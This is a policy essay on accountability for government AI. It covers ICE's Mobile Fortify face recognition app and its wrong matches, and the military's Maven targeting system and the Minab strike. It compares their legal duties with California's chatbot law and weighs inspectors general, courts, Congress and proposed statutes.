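Mobile Fortify is a smartphone app that lets federal immigration agents photograph someone's face and search for a match in government databases. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took technology that border officers had used on travellers and adapted it for use on American streets. Agents there may photograph anyone, in poor light and from a bad angle, whereas officers at an airport photograph people who expect to show a passport.

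Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that federal agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, by the migrant advocates Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), argues that the app was integral to a campaign in Minnesota, where the city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests. Neither figure shows how many arrests followed from a face match.

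ICE also plans to give local police a similar app, called the ICE Task Force Module. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that it could reach more than a thousand agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the figure at more than 1,200 departments in 32 states. The app's name suggests that it is for local officers who enforce immigration law with federal authority. It isn't clear whether a US state's limits on police face recognition would bind those officers while they act for ICE.

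The government has published no error rate for Mobile Fortify in street use, but an official's testimony in an Oregon court case revealed that the app had returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman. An agent who sees two names has reason to doubt both. If the app returns one wrong name and the agent doesn't try again, the mistake may go unnoticed.

A wrong match does more harm if agents trust it over other evidence. In 2025 Representative Bennie Thompson said that ICE officials had told Congress they treated a match as a definitive sign of someone's immigration status, and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate. According to internal ICE documents obtained by 404 Media, people couldn't refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

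No federal statute sets specific rules for how agents use face recognition on the street. ICE relies on its general power to question people it believes are foreign about their right to be in the country. The Constitution requires agents to have reasonable suspicion before detaining someone even briefly, but courts haven't settled whether they need any suspicion to photograph a face in public and search for it in a database.

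Information can also spread beyond the agency that collected it. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening. Someone who filmed an arrest could therefore face extra questions when re-entering the country. In *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*, Wilkins (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the Department of Homeland Security broke federal privacy law by secretly collecting data on people who document ICE operations.

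### The duties compared

The table compares the duties of the military and immigration agents with those California's SB 243 places on a company that runs a companion chatbot.

| Duty | Companion chatbot operator | US military using Maven | Immigration agents using Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | None under SB 243 | Pentagon rules require testing, but no statute sets an accuracy standard for targeting software | A White House memorandum requires testing and an impact assessment, but an official can waive them |
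| Notice to the person | Must say that the chatbot is AI if users could mistake it for a human | None | None at the time of the scan, though a public inventory lists the app |
| Incident reports | Yearly reports to the state from July 2027 on referrals to crisis services | Internal reviews and some reports to Congress | No duty to publish wrong matches |
| Outside audit | None | None, though an inspector general can investigate | None, though an inspector general can investigate |
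| Penalties | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Discipline or court martial for individuals | Discipline for individuals |
| Right to sue | Anyone whom a violation injures | Almost none for people harmed abroad | Limited claims under the Constitution, privacy law and tort law |

The chatbot operator doesn't have the strictest duties in every row. SB 243 requires no testing before launch, while the White House memorandum requires it of immigration agencies. (The biggest AI developers have further duties under other state laws, such as the yearly audit in Illinois.) It is therefore wrong to say that consumer AI is tightly regulated or that state AI has no rules.

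The duties differ much more in who can enforce them. A family in California can sue the operator, ask a judge to order the release of its internal documents, and collect damages. The White House wrote the memorandum and also decides whether immigration agencies are following it. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed ICE's use of Mobile Fortify as in operation, with an unfinished impact assessment. The memorandum gave agencies until April to comply, but a person agents scanned before then could not have sued over the unfinished assessment.

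California is also among the stricter states. New York's chatbot law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and many states have no such law. A table comparing Mobile Fortify with an ordinary chatbot in one of those states would show a much smaller gap.

### The condition of the substitutes

Where statutes say little, other institutions could still keep state uses in check.

Inspectors general are the closest thing these agencies have to outside auditors. They work inside departments but report to both the department head and Congress, and they can see secret files. In early 2026, the Homeland Security inspector general began auditing how the department handles biometric data. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and an inspector who expects dismissal may choose safer subjects. The law also lets the defense and homeland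 security secretaries halt an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must receive notice.

Congressional committees can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money. But a demand is weak without a subpoena, as Minab shows. The members who called for the findings in July still lacked them more than four months later. A committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas, so this could change when Democrats take over in January 2027. The administration could still resist in court or offer only a secret briefing, which would inform the members but not the public.

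Courts have done more for people in the United States than for those abroad. Much of what the public knows about Mobile Fortify comes from court filings and leaked documents. People wrongly arrested by federal officers can seek damages from the government, and citizens and permanent residents can sue over some misuses of their records. But these claims are narrow, and the Privacy Act, for example, generally allows damages only for intentional or wilful violations.

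The Minab families have almost no chance in an American court. The US government hasn't consented to damages claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998, because it considered the decision to strike the factory a political matter. The Pentagon can pay bereaved families, but they have no right to payment.

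The military's own checks have lost resources. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate's draft defence bill would require the office to test military AI. Congress can refuse the budget cut, but if it adopts both proposals, the office will have to do more testing with far fewer people.

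Michigan Public reports that Congress had also created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and that Hegseth scaled it back dramatically. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that imagery and initial intelligence should be only the first step in checking a target. Nobody can know whether a fully staffed office would have caught the mistake at Minab, but part of its purpose was to question such information.

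Suppliers' contract terms wouldn't have filled this gap. Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the war, but the limits Anthropic sought, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, wouldn't have stopped an officer from acting on a Maven recommendation. Suppliers also can't easily check what happens on a classified network, and the president's June memorandum aims to stop them from switching a system off.

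### Would more statutes mean more control?

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the law already binds the state. Whether or not they use AI, commanders must take feasible precautions before they attack, and immigration agents must respect the Constitution. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If so, the attack broke an existing rule, and a statute repeating it for AI would have added nothing.

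The civilian protection office supports this reply, because the executive shrank it even though Congress had passed a law to create it. A new law can also do harm by approving a practice that courts might otherwise have limited. For example, if Congress authorised face recognition during immigration stops under a few weak conditions, agents would have a firmer legal basis for using it than they have now.

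But the reply mainly works against statutes that restate general principles. Neither the laws of war nor the Constitution sets a maximum age for target data, requires an agency to publish the error rate of a face recognition app, or gives the Pentagon a deadline for releasing an investigation. A statute can do all three, and an outsider can easily tell whether an agency has missed a deadline, while it is far harder to judge whether a commander used "appropriate" judgment.

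The federal inventory of AI uses shows that even a modest disclosure law can help. It revealed that the assessment of Mobile Fortify was unfinished, which gave journalists and members of Congress something specific to ask about, although it didn't stop the scans. The public has no comparable record for Maven.

### Proposed remedies

The proposals for military AI would fix different parts of what seems to have gone wrong at Minab. The Senate draft's repository of AI failures might not include the attack, because officials could attribute it to old data and human error. A repository of every case of civilian harm in which AI played a part, whatever the cause, would avoid that argument.

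Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent it, "so they don't get them". The Pentagon could require software to compare every target with current maps of schools and hospitals, but if CNN's sources are right, planners already had warnings and ignored them. A more effective design would block the target until a named officer had rechecked the record, with an emergency procedure for troops under fire.

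Lewis also thinks the biggest risk is that no one will check the results after a strike. Just Security also notes that the Senate bills don't address reviews of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. Reviewing every strike in a campaign with 13,000 targets would be slow and expensive, but the Pentagon could review a random sample and every credible report of civilian deaths. Without reviews, neither Palantir nor its critics can show whether Maven makes attacks more accurate.

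Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill would write a civilian harm office into law. Given what happened to the existing one, the bill would do more if it also set a minimum staff or budget. Even then, it would depend on Congress to object if a defense secretary ignored the law.

In February 2026, Democrats proposed the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and border officers from using face recognition and let people sue over violations. That would make it stricter on face recognition than SB 243 is on chatbots. The ban would be easy to understand and enforce, but it would also end uses that are easier to justify, such as checking passports at airports. A narrower law could limit the technology to border crossings, or forbid agents from detaining anyone based on a match alone. Detroit's police accepted a similar limit on arrests after wrongly arresting Robert Williams.

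Rules on suppliers could indirectly cover some state uses, as the EU's AI Act already does for products with both civilian and security customers. A similar American law could require sellers of face recognition to test it on blurred and badly lit photographs and publish the results. An immigration agency would then get a better-tested product, or at least know how often it makes mistakes on such photographs.

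Just Security suggests another kind of supplier rule, for exports. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, but it seems to have no standards for weighing the risk to civilians when military AI is transferred abroad. Spyware controls could serve as a model. The export rules would limit which foreign armies and police forces could buy the systems, but not how the US military used its own.

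A rule on suppliers can't cover everything that matters. Testing Claude or Maven before sale wouldn't have caught the mislabeled school, because the error was in the Defense Intelligence Agency's data. Suppliers also don't decide how many targets an officer must review in an hour or whether an agent believes a birth certificate. Companies could build versions only for government customers, which lawmakers might exempt, as California did in its law on training data.

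The most useful supplier rule may be one that requires suppliers to build in records that users can't alter. Maven could log the age of the intelligence behind each target, the warnings it displayed and the name of the officer who dismissed them. Investigators could then rely less on memory and anonymous accounts. But the Pentagon could withhold the log, as it has withheld the Minab findings, unless Congress also gave an inspector general or a committee the right to see it.
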